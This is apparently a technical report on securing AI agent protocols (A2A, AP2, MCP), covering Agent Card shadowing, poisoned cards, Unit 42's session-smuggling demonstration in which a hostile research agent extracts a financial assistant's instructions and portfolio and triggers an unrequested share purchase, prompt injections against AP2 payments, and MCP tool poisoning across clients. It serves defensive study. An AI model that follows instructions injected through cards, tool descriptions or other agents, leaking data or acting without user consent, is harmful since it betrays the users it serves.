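An attacker can copy the supplier's card and change only the address to which clients send requests, an attack Fu and colleagues call shadowing. The supplier's signature no longer matches the card, so the attacker deletes it, signs the altered card with a new key and sets `jku` to a server the attacker controls. The client fetches the public key from that server and completes every verification step correctly. The signature is valid, but it proves only that whoever signed the card controls the key at an address given in the card.

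Fetching the key over an encrypted connection, as the specification recommends, does not help, because an attacker can get a certificate for their own domain. The specification lets clients use a store of trusted keys instead, but does not require it. A2ABreak identified this gap in key trust. Ghumare also distinguishes integrity from identity, and advises clients to verify the signature and then decide separately whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the key.

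In AG2, the implementer writes a function that takes the key identifier and the `jku` address and returns the key to use. The function in AG2's example ignores both values and returns one key that the client already holds, so a hostile address has no effect. A function that fetched the key from whatever address it received would also run without error.

A client could require the key's address to be on the supplier's own domain. That stops the crude version of the attack, but it proves little more than the domain's certificate does. Unlike the certificate, the signature stays with the card when the card passes through a cache or registry. It also helps when an intruder takes over the supplier's web server but cannot reach the private key, so AG2 advises keeping that key out of the program that serves the card. Some suppliers may not keep the key secret at all. Lumar's *A2A agent card* lists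 automated checks on published cards, including one for test keys copied from standards documents, whose private halves anyone can look up.

### True claims and safe text

Even with the right key, a signature doesn't prove that the supplier's claims are true. If the card advertises a certified pump engineer but the agent is a general chatbot, the signature is still valid. A dishonest agent could accept a confidential design, keep it and send back an invented report without causing a protocol error.

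Lotfi and colleagues propose that third parties attest to an agent's skills by signing a statement that links a particular skill to the agent's identity, its signing key and a validity period. Before delegating a sensitive task, the client would have to verify this statement with a key from its own list of trusted attesters and ignore any `jku` address in the card. A2A's extension mechanism could carry the statement. DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* (2026) suggests a related approach using verifiable credentials, in which independent bodies sign claims about qualifications or regulatory status.

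Someone would have to test the skills, and clients would have to agree on which attesters to trust. An attester for pump engineering needs test cases, staff and probably liability insurance, and the supplier will pass the cost on to its customers. An attestation can also become outdated as soon as the supplier changes its model or instructions. The paper acknowledges that attestation would not guarantee what an agent does on a given task. Attestation seems worth the expense for a few high-risk skills but hard to justify for a weather service.

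Signing protects a card's free-text fields from later changes, but it does not check whether the text is hostile. If Keysight's hotel agent had signed its own poisoned card, verification would have confirmed that the instructions arrived intact. The same would happen if an intruder edited the card before the supplier's system signed it.

A signature also does not prove that a card is current, because neither the card nor the required part of the signature header has an expiry date. An attacker could serve an old card that lists a withdrawn skill or an abandoned address, and its signature would pass for as long as the client accepts the key.

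### How many cards carry a signature?

There appears to be no published count of signed cards. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues collected 310 cards but do not report how many had signatures. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026), an AI-generated survey of companies' programming interfaces, found cards on 65 of 22,341 hosts, but a conforming client could read only ten of the 65. The survey's published summary gives no figure for signatures either, though a supplier that gets the basic format wrong is unlikely to produce the canonical JSON needed for signing.

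*Your Agent Card is Naked* (Pico, 2026) makes the boldest claim, that every card in production is unsigned. It then says that almost none are signed, and it doesn't describe a sample. Pico's company, which sells trust scores for agents, had begun signing its card that week. But it put the signature in a field called `card_signature`, while A2A's field is `signatures`, so a client that followed the specification would treat the card as unsigned.

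Signing is probably rare, then, but nobody has quantified how rare. The rarer it is, the more suppliers implementers would lose by requiring signatures.

### What implementers can add

In AG2, signing and verification of agent cards are both off by default. Once a client has a verifier, it rejects unsigned cards as well as those with invalid signatures, since an attacker could otherwise delete the signature. It also checks cards that come from a registry or cache, and the fuller cards that some agents show only after login. Requiring signatures takes little programming because A2A's SDKs already include the functions. The main drawback is that the purchasing company loses suppliers that cannot sign yet. For those suppliers, the company could review the card by hand and store a fixed copy, which A2A permits, then update the copy by hand whenever the supplier's address or login method changes.

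With **a fixed list of keys**, the company obtains each supplier's public key through a separate channel, such as the one it used to sign the contract, and accepts no other key from that supplier. It also fixes the list of permitted algorithms, so that a card cannot select a weaker one. This defeats the `jku` attack completely, but staff have to collect keys, track replacements and quickly remove a stolen key from every client. Planned replacements need not cause an outage, because a card can carry signatures from both the old and new keys, and AG2 accepts the card if either signature is valid. This is a small amount of work for ten pump suppliers, but a travel agent that wants to deal with any hotel in the world could not do it.

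A2A has no standard registry, so a company that wants a registry of approved agents has to build, buy or join one. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) describes a registry in which each entry includes fingerprints of the agent's certificates, its current status, a trust level and a reference to a transparency log, a record that makes secret changes easier to detect. The lookup service removes expired, revoked and untrusted agents before it returns any candidates. Many clients can then rely on the same vetting, but new suppliers have to wait for approval, and anyone who breaks into the registry can mislead all its users at once.

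Clients need to detect changes to a card because a supplier can turn hostile after approval, or someone can break into its systems. Fu and colleagues found that version 0.2.11 of the A2A software kit neither compared card versions nor warned of changes, and that clients learned of a new card only when they fetched it again. A client can store a fingerprint of the canonical card at approval and hold any card that differs until a person has reviewed it. Checking the fingerprint is safer than checking the version number, which an attacker could leave unchanged. The fingerprint check also catches old cards that someone serves again.

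Alerts take staff time, and some suppliers will trigger them constantly. AG2, for example, lets a server rewrite its card for every request, including the description. A client could reduce the number of alerts by alerting staff only when addresses, logins or free text change, and by requiring suppliers whose cards change constantly to provide a stable one.

SECCARD, a scanner built by Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, checks the text of agent cards using fixed rules and a separate language model that has no tools and only gives a verdict. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the model part caught 97% of 600 poisoned versions of 60 real cards and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals. On the 310 cards from the open internet, it caught 25 of the 28 that people had labelled suspicious or malicious and wrongly flagged 14 of the other 282.

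Results varied widely with the choice of judge. Mistral Nemo, a small open model, caught only 34% of the poisoned versions. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 bad cards from the internet but flagged almost half of the good ones. Scanning each card took about one to 17 seconds, which is tolerable if the client scans once and stores the result. The tests included no attacker who kept rewriting a card until it passed, so the 97% is best read as performance against attackers who do not know the scanner is there.

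**Selection by structured fields.** The most thorough measure is to keep the supplier's prose away from the model that selects agents. Ordinary code can look up the kind of task in a table and return the approved agents for it, filtered by facts such as file format, region or contract price. If a model has to choose between them, the company can write the descriptions itself. The model would then not have received the boast in the SpiderLabs test or the repeated description that led GPT-4o and Gemini to select an agent. This approach would also have kept Keysight's instructions out of the plan, provided the host kept the card's text out of every later prompt as well.

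Using the card's own structured fields would not achieve this. The supplier chooses the strings for a skill's identifier and tags, and A2A gives them no fixed meaning, so a rogue agent can tag itself with every trade. The table has to contain the company's own categories, and someone must maintain it. The company also loses much of the convenience that Agent Cards are meant to provide, since its agent can no longer discover an unknown supplier and start work within seconds. That loss is small for an agent that places orders with company money. It matters more for a research assistant that only reads public information, because a bad choice would do less harm and a wide choice would be more useful.

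## Agent session smuggling: hidden instructions and missing user consent

A poisoned Agent Card reaches the client once, before any work begins, but a remote agent that already has a task can send many messages and adapt each one to the client's last answer. In October 2025, Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack that exploits this and named it agent session smuggling. The remote agent inserts extra instructions into an open A2A session, between the client's request and the expected answer.

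### A request for market news

Unit 42 built a financial assistant to serve the user and a malicious research assistant to supply it with news over A2A. The financial assistant had access to the user's investment portfolio and a tool for buying shares. In one demonstration, the user asked the financial assistant for the portfolio and then for a briefing on the AI market, which it delegated to the research assistant.

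The research assistant replied with what looked like clarifying questions. By answering them, the financial assistant gradually revealed its system instructions, its list of tools, each tool's input format and its whole conversation with the user, including the portfolio. In its activity log, the 17 rows between the news request (row 10) and the final answer (row 28) all belong to the smuggled exchange. The user then received the briefing as if nothing had happened.

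In the other demonstration, the user asked only for news, but the financial assistant bought 10 shares. The research assistant had answered the news request with additional "processing requirements", which led the financial assistant to call its own `buy_stock` tool. Unit 42 assumed here that the attacker already knew the financial assistant's tools, either from public information or from an earlier session like the one above.

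Unit 42's demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but not how often it would work. Unit 42 gives no success rates and had not seen the attack in the wild, and it sells products that it recommends as defences. It also says that the attack exploits no flaw in A2A itself. The protocol allows every message that the research assistant sent.

### Why several turns help

An instruction injected into a document gets one attempt, and the attacker may never find out if the model ignores it. A hostile agent, by contrast, receives the refusal and can reword the request or split it into questions that each look reasonable. For example, a research service might ask what the reader already owns or how much detail the reader wants, and a filter that examines one message at a time would find little wrong with either question.

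A2A also makes such questions look normal, because its "input required" state exists so that remote agents can ask them. Both agents keep the session history, so each answer can shape the next question. Unit 42 cites earlier research that found attacks spread over several turns much harder to defend models against. It considers the risk lower when one administrator controls all the agents, and also with MCP, whose servers usually run isolated calls with no model behind them. However, MCP does allow developers to put a model behind a tool.

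The user has little chance of noticing the attack. Unit 42 could watch the exchange because it used a developer interface that displays every internal step. An ordinary chat application shows the user's messages and the assistant's final replies, so the user would have seen only the request for news and the reply. The 10 shares would have appeared in the brokerage account without any mention in the conversation.

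### The defences that Unit 42 proposed

Unit 42 emphasises most the need for human approval of sensitive actions, through a channel that the model cannot influence. The software that runs the agent pauses before the action and asks the user in a fixed part of the application or by push notification. If the model wrote the question, an attacker who controlled the model could control the wording.

This would have given the user a chance to stop the purchase, but it would not have prevented the leak, because the financial assistant disclosed the conversation just by answering questions, without using a sensitive tool.

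Unit 42 suggests context grounding for that problem. The client records the purpose of the user's request at the start, compares each later instruction from the remote agent with that purpose, and ends the session if the topic drifts too far. Unit 42 reports no test of this method. Drift can be hard to detect because a question about the user's holdings is quite close to a briefing on AI shares, and a patient attacker can move away from the topic in small steps.

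A sturdier option is to limit what the session can reveal. The client could give the conversation with the research assistant to a separate copy of the model that receives only the news request. That copy would have no trading tool, and it could not disclose the portfolio or chat history because it would never receive them. The briefing would be less personal, which seems a minor loss for general news but would defeat the purpose if the user wanted advice on the portfolio.

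Unit 42's remaining suggestions are to verify agents through signed cards and to show users what their agent is doing. It acknowledges that signed cards would not stop a trusted agent that an attacker has compromised. A live display might help an attentive user notice a long, odd exchange, but a share purchase could go through before the user had read about it.

### How A2A pauses a task for approval

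In A2A 1.0, an agent can stop and ask for a missing credential, such as an OAuth token for another service, or for human approval before a destructive action. Section 7.6 of the A2A Protocol specification, on in-task authorisation, uses the task state "auth required" for both. The specification's list of states explains this state only as "authentication is required", so a developer who reads only that list could miss its use for approvals.

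AGNTCY gives the example of an agent that is repairing a slow online checkout and wants to restart the live payments service. The exchange would go as follows:

1. The repair agent must be tracking its work as a task. It sets the task to "auth required" and attaches a message explaining what it needs, unless the two sides have arranged another way to convey the details.
2. The client reacts. It may negotiate, correct or reject the request, pass it to a person, another agent or a service, or grant the authorisation itself.
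3. The approval goes back as a "credential", the specification's word for whatever represents it. It normally travels outside the A2A messages.
4. The repair agent may resume as soon as it has the credential, without a further message from the client. A client that is not following the task can therefore miss the moment when work restarts.

If the client is doing a task for another agent, it can set its own task to "auth required" and pass the request to that agent. This is how the freight agent's request reached the employee in the earlier example of multi-hop identity loss.

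Section 7.6 lets a client satisfy the request through another agent or a service, so the chain need not end with a person. Version 1.0 does not define what an approval covers, so one implementer might treat it as permission for a single restart and another as permission for anything the repair agent does until the task ends. Under the stricter working draft quoted by AGNTCY, entering the state does not authorise any particular operation, and agents may not assume that a credential covers later messages on the same task unless the implementation, the issuer or an extension provides for that.

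Products differ in how they return the credential. The integration company MuleSoft offers a policy that checks the body of the A2A message for an access token and returns "auth required" if it finds none. The specification permits this if both sides have agreed to it. An experimental extension from the A2A Project lets a remote agent request digitally signed credentials during a task. It standardises how a client proves something, but not when an agent should ask for proof.

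### A hostile agent need not ask

Under section 7.6, the remote agent decides when to pause a task. An honest research assistant that needed access to a paid database would set its task to "auth required" and wait. Unit 42's malicious research assistant had no reason to pause, and no other party to the protocol could tell that it should have done so.

The financial assistant bought the shares with its own tool and login, outside the task it had delegated to the research assistant. That task could have remained at "working" throughout, because a remote task's state does not restrict what the client does with its own tools.

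The client therefore needs its own approval step, in ordinary code between the model's tool call and the tool. A policy engine should decide which actions trigger it. If the financial assistant were itself working for another agent over A2A, its software could use "auth required" to send the approval request up to the user. The standard would carry the request, but the assistant's software would still have to recognise that a share purchase needs approval.

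A hostile agent might also misuse the state by pausing the task and writing a plausible reason for the user to grant it access. The client should trust that reason no more than it trusts an artifact.

### A proposal for a separate consent state

Some months before version 1.0 appeared, Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025) suggested adding a `USER_CONSENT_REQUIRED` task state in *Proposal for Improving Google A2A Protocol*. The user's application would show a dedicated prompt, and the task would stay paused until the end user explicitly agreed. They contrasted this with "input required", which signals only that information is missing.

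The new consent state would mean that a person must answer, whereas 1.0 lets a client have another agent resolve an "auth required" task. However, it would not prove that a person had answered, and a malicious agent could skip it as easily as it can skip "auth required".

Other parts of the proposal would do more to prevent the share purchase. Tokens for sensitive operations would expire after one use or after a set time between 30 seconds and five minutes. Each token would cover one narrow purpose, such as paying $1,000 to a named hotel on a named date. Sensitive data would go directly from the user to the service that needs it, without passing through the agents.

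In a worked example of a holiday booking, the user's agent asks for approval of three payments: $1,000 for a hotel, $500 for a flight and $50 for a taxi. It then obtains a five-minute token for those payments from the user's bank and passes it to a booking agent. Before paying, the bank contacts the user directly and asks for an SMS code or a biometric check. The agents still handle the token, but they cannot complete the payment without the user.

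A brokerage that worked this way would have contacted the user before buying the 10 shares, whether or not either agent was honest. Narrow tokens would have helped too, since a request for news gives no reason to issue a token for a trade. Short token lifetimes matter less here because they limit what a thief can do later with a stolen token, but not what a misled agent does while the token is valid. They also fit badly with long tasks, because a five-minute token may expire before the agent needs it, and the user then has to approve again.

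None of this would have stopped the leak of the conversation, which required no token. To prevent such leaks, the July 2025 text recommends keeping sensitive data away from agents altogether. It supports this with a test on n8n, a workflow automation platform, in which one agent had private information and instructions not to reveal it, and a second agent was built only to extract it. The second agent succeeded without advanced tactics. The text doesn't give the model, number of attempts or success rate, so the test only illustrates the problem. The test also did not include any of the proposed remedies.

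IETF's *AAuth-Protocol* (2026), a later Internet-Draft, also describes a direct channel to the user. It allows the server that issues an agent's tokens to contact the user by email, push notification or messaging when it needs an approval. This is optional (a MAY), so a server could conform without offering it.

### AP2 and its signed mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google developed, specifies in detail how an agent can prove to a shop and a payment company that its user authorised a purchase. According to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026), the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, announced on 28 April 2026 that Google had donated AP2 to it. A working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is developing the alliance's payment specifications, starting from AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent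 framework. AP2's current release, 0.2.0, is still well short of a finished standard.

AP2 records consent in mandates, which are digital documents signed so that any later change can be detected. A Checkout Mandate covers the items and terms and goes to the merchant, while a Payment Mandate authorises payment with a particular payment method. An open mandate contains the user's goals and limits before the cart is settled. A closed mandate covers one specific, final purchase. AP2 version 0.1 used a different scheme of intent, cart and payment mandates, and FARIGATE, a product that checks mandates, warns its customers not to confuse the two schemes.

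How much the user sees depends on the AP2 mode. In "human present" mode, the user looks at the final checkout and explicitly approves both it and the payment. In "human not present" mode, the user approves only a set of constraints, and the agent later assembles and approves the closed mandates on the user's behalf. PaymentsJournal's *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* gives the example of buying concert tickets the moment they go on sale.

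Suppose a shopper wants waterproof boots in size 42. The merchant returns a signed checkout for one pair at €120 plus €8 for delivery, and the shopper approves the €128 total. UCP is a separate standard for online checkouts, and its *AP2 Mandates* sets the rules for using AP2 with it. Under these rules, the mandate must contain the full checkout, including the merchant's signature, so the signature on the mandate also covers the merchant's signature. If anyone changes the price or swaps the boots, verification fails. The merchant cannot claim to have offered other terms, and the shopper will find it hard to deny having approved these. The payment processor must also return a signed receipt, whether it accepts or rejects the payment.

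If the shopper was away, the signatures prove less. The shopper may have signed only for waterproof boots at no more than €150, without approving the specific pair the agent chose.

A similar rule for share trades would have stopped Unit 42's purchase if the brokerage had required a closed mandate signed by the user, since the user had not signed one. It might not have helped a user who had earlier signed an open mandate for share purchases up to some amount, because ten shares could easily fall within that limit.

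### Valid signatures on unwanted purchases

AP2's security document accepts that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and tells implementers to treat every agent as a potential attacker. To limit the damage, AP2 checks each closed mandate against the user's constraints. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), who made the consent-state proposal, tested how well this works in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*. They ran AP2's unmodified sample code, version 0.2.0, with a malicious merchant that could write anything in its product descriptions.

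They built on *Whispers of Wealth* by Debi and colleagues, the first published prompt injections against AP2, which used ten trials of a single task, buying basketball shoes. The new tests were much larger and covered three kinds of attack:

| What the merchant's text changes | What happens | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The credential lookup | The agent fetches another customer's payment methods | 90% (45 of 50) |
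| The cart | The signed cart contains an extra item, a changed price or a wrong total | 56% (28 of 50) |
| The choice of product | The agent recommends a more expensive product because of a false claim | 73.3% |

The first two rates are for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the default model in the sample code, and the last is for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The false claim worked on the older model only 23.3% of the time. A successful lookup revealed labels such as a card's brand and last four digits, not full card numbers. The lookup happened before any mandate existed, so checking mandates could not have caught it.

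The attack on the product choice is the most troubling for a system built on consent, because it contains no instruction. In the boots example, the merchant would falsely claim that the €120 pair had been discontinued and replaced by a €180 pair. The agent would accept this claim and recommend the €180 pair. The shopper would see those boots at that price and approve them. Every signature would verify, and the mandate would accurately record a decision based on false information.

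These rates are probably towards the high end, because they come from the last of three rounds in which the researchers improved the attack's wording against an undefended agent. The sample agent they attacked also left the constraints empty, whereas AP2's other sample agent sets a price range and a list of permitted payees. Still, the false-claim attack worked to some degree on all 17 Google models they tried, on three unrelated agent frameworks and on Google's own consumer assistant. It succeeded only 1.2% of the time against one of two models from other companies, so training seems able to help. But a merchant or payment company cannot choose which model the shopper uses.

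Louck and colleagues propose a defence in which the wallet uses the login session to determine whose payment methods to use, so the agent can no longer name another customer. Ordinary code then compares each line of the cart with the listing the agent displayed. In their tests, these checks blocked the lookup and cart attacks and raised no false alarms, which is plausible because they compare identities and prices without interpreting prose.

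Such checks cannot detect the false claim. The defence instead asks the user for confirmation when the agent picks the more expensive of two matching products and the user has set no budget. Skipping this question when there is a budget spares the user a prompt, but it also lets the merchant steer the agent to a more expensive product within that budget. A shopper who allowed up to €200 would not be told about the switch from €120 to €180.

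The team also tried comparing the meaning of the signed cart with the user's request, which resembles the context grounding that Unit 42 suggested. This worked poorly when the request named a category rather than a particular product, because every candidate looked dissimilar to the request. A threshold strict enough to catch attacks also rejected many legitimate carts. "A briefing on the AI market" is just as broad a request, so I expect a client that grounds its sessions this way to face the same trade-off.

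### Approval fatigue

The 2025 proposal by Louck and colleagues warns against asking users for more approvals, even if a false claim can survive one. It cites a Palo Alto Networks article on consent fatigue, in which people who face frequent requests start to approve them without reading. The article compares this to the fatigue caused by repeated login prompts. The comparison is sensible, but it doesn't measure how people behave with agents, and the proposal gives no figure for how quickly their attention fades.

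An employee who answers 40 prompts a day over 230 working days sees 9,200 a year. If one of those is an attack, approving without reading would be harmless the other 9,199 times.

Judging by Unit 42's logs, approval prompts are probably more useful before a share purchase than before every outgoing answer. The leak took 17 rows of alternating calls and responses, so a client that asked the user to approve each answer would have shown about eight prompts for one news briefing, most of them about questions that looked innocent. The share purchase would have needed only one prompt, and a user who had asked for news would have found it very strange.

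Grouping actions also reduces the number of approvals. In the holiday example, one approval covers the hotel, the flight and the taxi, and the token works only for those payments. This suits related actions that a person can take in at a glance. An attacker could hide a bad item near the bottom of a group of thirty, so the software should limit group size and show separately any item the user did not request.

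### What an approval screen should show

AGNTCY argues that an approver needs to see both the objective they originally delegated and the specific action the agent now proposes. Restarting the payments service, for example, may be right or reckless depending on what the engineer asked for. AGNTCY's own approval notification shows the calling agent, the service it is calling and the tool. For the smuggled purchase, this would usefully show that the financial assistant was trying to use `buy_stock`, but not how many shares it was trying to buy or that the user had asked for news.

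Putting this together with Unit 42's advice to keep the model out of the prompt, a screen for the share purchase could look like this:

| Line on the screen | Content | Where the software gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Buy 10 shares, with the company's name | The arguments of the tool call |
| Cost | The total price and the account that will pay | The brokerage |
| Your request | The user's own words, asking for AI market news | A copy stored when the request arrived |
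| Outside agents | The research assistant, with the number of messages it has sent | The client's session log |

Ordinary code fills in every line of the screen. The screen omits any reason a model might give for the purchase, because the research assistant could have supplied that reason. The user can see that buying shares has little to do with a request for news, even without knowing about prompt injection.

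Purchases need one more line on the screen. In the boots example, the shopper needs to see that the search also returned a matching pair at €120, and that the claim that this pair is discontinued comes from the shop. Even a careful shopper has no reason to object if the cheaper pair isn't shown.

The hardest cases are those in which the harmful action fits the request. Suppose an employee tells the purchasing agent to order pumps and pay the supplier, and the agent proposes a payment to an account number that someone slipped into the quote. Few people know a supplier's account number by heart, so the approval screen has to show the old number next to the new one and identify the quote as the source of the new number. The employee can then call the supplier on a phone number the company already had on file.

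## The Model Context Protocol: who checks a tool call before it runs

Unlike an A2A message, an MCP tool call puts the tool's name and arguments in separate fields, so ordinary code can read what an agent is about to do. MCP requires the server to check that a call is valid and that the caller has access, but it only recommends that the host application check whether the user wants the call. Some hosts ask a person, some apply rules, and some rely on the model to refuse.

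### How a tool reaches the model

The client first requests the server's catalogue of tools. For the purchasing agent, the server that holds supplier records might include this one:

```json
{
  "name": "update_supplier",
  "description": "Change a supplier's contact or payment details",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "supplier_id": { "type": "string" },
      "bank_account": { "type": "string" }
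    },
    "required": ["supplier_id"]
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": false, "destructiveHint": true }
}
```

The input schema defines the arguments the tool accepts. The host puts the name, description and schema into the model's context. The client forwards the model's calls to the server and passes back the results.

A tool's description is meant to influence the model. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification, advises a server that creates shopping baskets to put their expiry time in the tool's description so that the model can take it into account. A client therefore can't treat every description that steers the model as an attack.

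Results can be plain text or structured data. If a server publishes an output schema, its structured results MUST match the schema and the client SHOULD check that they do. As in A2A, a string field, such as the description of conditions in the specification's weather example, can still hold any sentence. Clients SHOULD also pass error messages to the model, such as one about a badly formatted date, so that it can correct its call.

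### Poisoned descriptions and switched descriptions

Tool poisoning is prompt injection through a tool's description or results. An attacker who puts instructions in a description usually controls the server or the software package it came in. The attack can work even if the user never asks for the poisoned tool, because the model reads its description along with the others in the catalogue. Instructions in a result can come through a legitimate server, as when an email tool returns a stranger's message.

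The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance issued in May, describes a demonstration in which a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server were connected to the same client. The malicious server's tool descriptions led the client to expose the user's WhatsApp messages without notice or approval. The server had offered a harmless description at installation and switched to the hostile one after its second use, so a user who read the description carefully before approving it would not have seen the hostile version.

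How easily an attacker can make this switch depends on where the server runs. Schneider points out in *Why MCP security is different* that the operator of a remote server can change a description at any time, whereas changing one on a local server requires a package update that the user installs. The update lets the user compare the two versions, but few people do.

MCP recommends (SHOULD) but does not require that servers notify clients when their tool lists change, and a hostile operator would not send the notification. A client can store a fingerprint of each approved tool definition and withhold any tool whose definition changes, as it can with an Agent Card. The fingerprint should cover the schema as well as the description, because an attacker could use a new text argument to extract data. The reviewer should fetch the tool list with the agent's login, because a server may offer different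 tools to callers with different permissions.

Fingerprints are no help with results, which are supposed to change from call to call.

### Seven clients and four poisoned tools

*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists 57 threats to MCP systems and gives each a DREAD score out of 50, the sum of its ratings for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Tool poisoning scored 46.5 (10 + 7.5 + 9 + 10 + 10). The ratings are the researchers' own and, as they acknowledge, subjective, so the score is mostly useful for explaining why they chose tool poisoning for their experiment.

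In November 2025 the team connected seven clients to a test server with four poisoned tools, then made ordinary requests such as adding two numbers. The tools were designed to make the client read private files, log the user's other tool calls, display a link with a hidden destination, or download and run a script. "Partial" in the table means the attack went ahead with warnings or limits.

| Client | Private files | Logging | Hidden link | Remote script |
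|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |

Of the 28 outcomes, 16 were safe, seven partial and five unsafe, with four of the unsafe ones in Cursor. Some of the safe results did not come from a security feature. Gemini CLI and Claude Code resisted the hidden link because they run in a text terminal, where the attack couldn't produce a clickable link. Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue protected the private files because the model refused to read them. No client scanned tool descriptions thoroughly before accepting them, and five did not scan them at all.

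The file attack also exposed a weakness in approval prompts. The addition tool took a third argument, for text, and the tool's description instructed the model to fill it with the contents of private files. Claude Desktop and Cline listed every argument in their approval dialogs, but users had to scroll sideways to see all of a long value, and someone who had just asked for a sum would have little reason to do so.

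Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, but their results do not establish this because the clients did not all run the same model. Cursor used several models under its default setting, Gemini CLI used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Langflow used Claude Opus 4, and Cline used a Grok model as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5. The three clients that ran only Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Claude Desktop, Continue and Claude Code) each had three safe results and one partial, though on different attacks. Cursor's failures could be due as much to its models as to its design.

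The script test is also hard to interpret because Cursor and Cline ran the script when the user explicitly asked them to, which is not quite the same as following a poisoned description. All the tested versions are about a year old, and the team reported its findings to the vendors, so the table is better evidence that protection varied between clients than a guide to which one to use today.

### The wording on human confirmation

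The Tools specification states that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse a tool call. Applications SHOULD also show which tools the model can use, indicate when it calls one and ask for confirmation. The specification separately lists steps that clients SHOULD take: confirming sensitive operations, showing the arguments before the call goes out, validating results before the model reads them, and logging tool use.

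The standard's general overview sounds stricter. In the November 2025 revision, Model Context Protocol (2025) tells hosts that they "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", and a draft from mid-2026 keeps that sentence. But this "must" is in lower case, so it is not a formal requirement. According to the draft, the protocol itself cannot enforce principles such as this one. A product that runs every call without asking the user can therefore still claim to conform if its developer had a good reason to depart from the recommendation.

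Most of the capitalised requirements apply to the server, which MUST validate inputs, control access, rate-limit calls and sanitise outputs. These rules help when an honest server faces a hostile or misled client, but they do little for the user of a hostile server, because its operator won't sanitise the text that carries the attack.

Clients MUST treat annotations, the optional labels that describe a tool's behaviour, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and each client decides which servers to trust. Model Context Protocol's *Record Class McpSchema.ToolAnnotations*, part of the documentation for MCP's Java software kit, states that clients should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server. The model still receives that server's description of the tool, and may rely on little else when making its decisions.

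### Four hints with cautious defaults

The annotations include four true-or-false hints, which MCP has had since March 2025. If a server leaves one out, the client is supposed to assume the riskier answer.

| Hint | What it indicates | Default | What a client might do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip confirmation if true |
| `destructiveHint` | A change may delete or overwrite something | True | Show a warning if true |
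| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure if true |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside people or systems | True | Examine the result more closely if true |

A tool with no annotations therefore counts as one that may destroy data and bring in outside text. The Model Context Protocol project acknowledged in March 2026 that many servers omit the hints and that clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

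Reviewers questioned the idea from the start. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag that could not be trusted, and Basil Hosmer wanted clients to ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The project compromised by calling every annotation a hint and leaving each client to decide how much weight to give it.

The hints are useful when the server is trusted. A company that runs its own supplier database can label the lookup tool read-only and the update tool destructive, and its host can ask for approval only before updates. A policy engine can combine the hints with other facts, for example to block outside tools in any session that has accessed private data. According to the March account, no client displayed annotations in its approval prompts or let users filter tools by them. The closest feature in production was GitHub's read-only mode, which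 about 17% of its users had switched on.

According to the same account, a hint does not make a model resist an injected instruction, and the operator of an untrusted server can label a tool that deletes files as read-only. Anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool cannot send data out should use network controls or a sandbox.

A label on one tool also can't describe the danger of combining it with others. The project borrows Simon Willison's idea of the "lethal trifecta", which holds that an agent is open to data theft if it can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. Researchers demonstrated a version of this with a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool that runs code. Users routinely combine tools from several servers, so a search tool that is safe in one session may be the first step of a theft in another.

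The current hints also don't separate tools that bring in untrusted text from tools that can leak secrets. `openWorldHint` covers both a tool that reads a public web page and one that posts to it. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes a proposed `egressHint` for tools that can send data out, and a proposed `reversibleHint` to separate moving a file to the bin from deleting it permanently. Reading and sending still overlap in practice, because a web search sends its query to someone else's server, and a misled model could put private data in the query.

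### SEP-1913: labels that follow the data

SEP-1913, a Specification Enhancement Proposal (MCP's process for changes) by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, would extend annotations from tools to the data they return. Morrow summarises it in the discussion of *SEP-1862*, listing labels for sensitive data, private data, content from outside and suspected malicious activity, as well as a record of where the data came from. Each item in a result can have its own labels, so a search tool could mark one email as external and the next as internal. Requests would carry labels too.

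The labels accumulate over a session. After each result, the session's sensitivity becomes the higher of its old level and the result's, so it never falls. A true-or-false label stays true for the session once any item sets it, so one private item makes the whole session private. Origins are added to the session's record and never removed.

Suppose the purchasing agent works under these rules:

1. It reads the company's record for the pump supplier, which the database server labels private and of medium sensitivity. The session is now private and medium.
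2. It fetches the supplier's quote through a tool that labels it as outside content of low sensitivity. The session stays private and medium, and now also contains outside content.
3. The model produces a call that would email the company's payment terms to a new address. The host sees that the session has mixed private data with a stranger's text, and it stops the call or asks a person.

The host can do this without detecting the injected instruction, because it responds to the combination whether or not the quote is hostile. That is the scheme's attraction but also its main drawback, since an honest quote triggers the same question. An agent that handles suppliers all day would have a private, sensitive and externally influenced session by mid-morning, and every outgoing message after that would trigger the question. Starting a fresh session for each order would help, provided the agent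 did not need information from the earlier ones.

The labels come from the server, so a hostile operator can leave them off. They are most useful when a trustworthy server returns untrusted content, as with email, calendars, support tickets and quotes.

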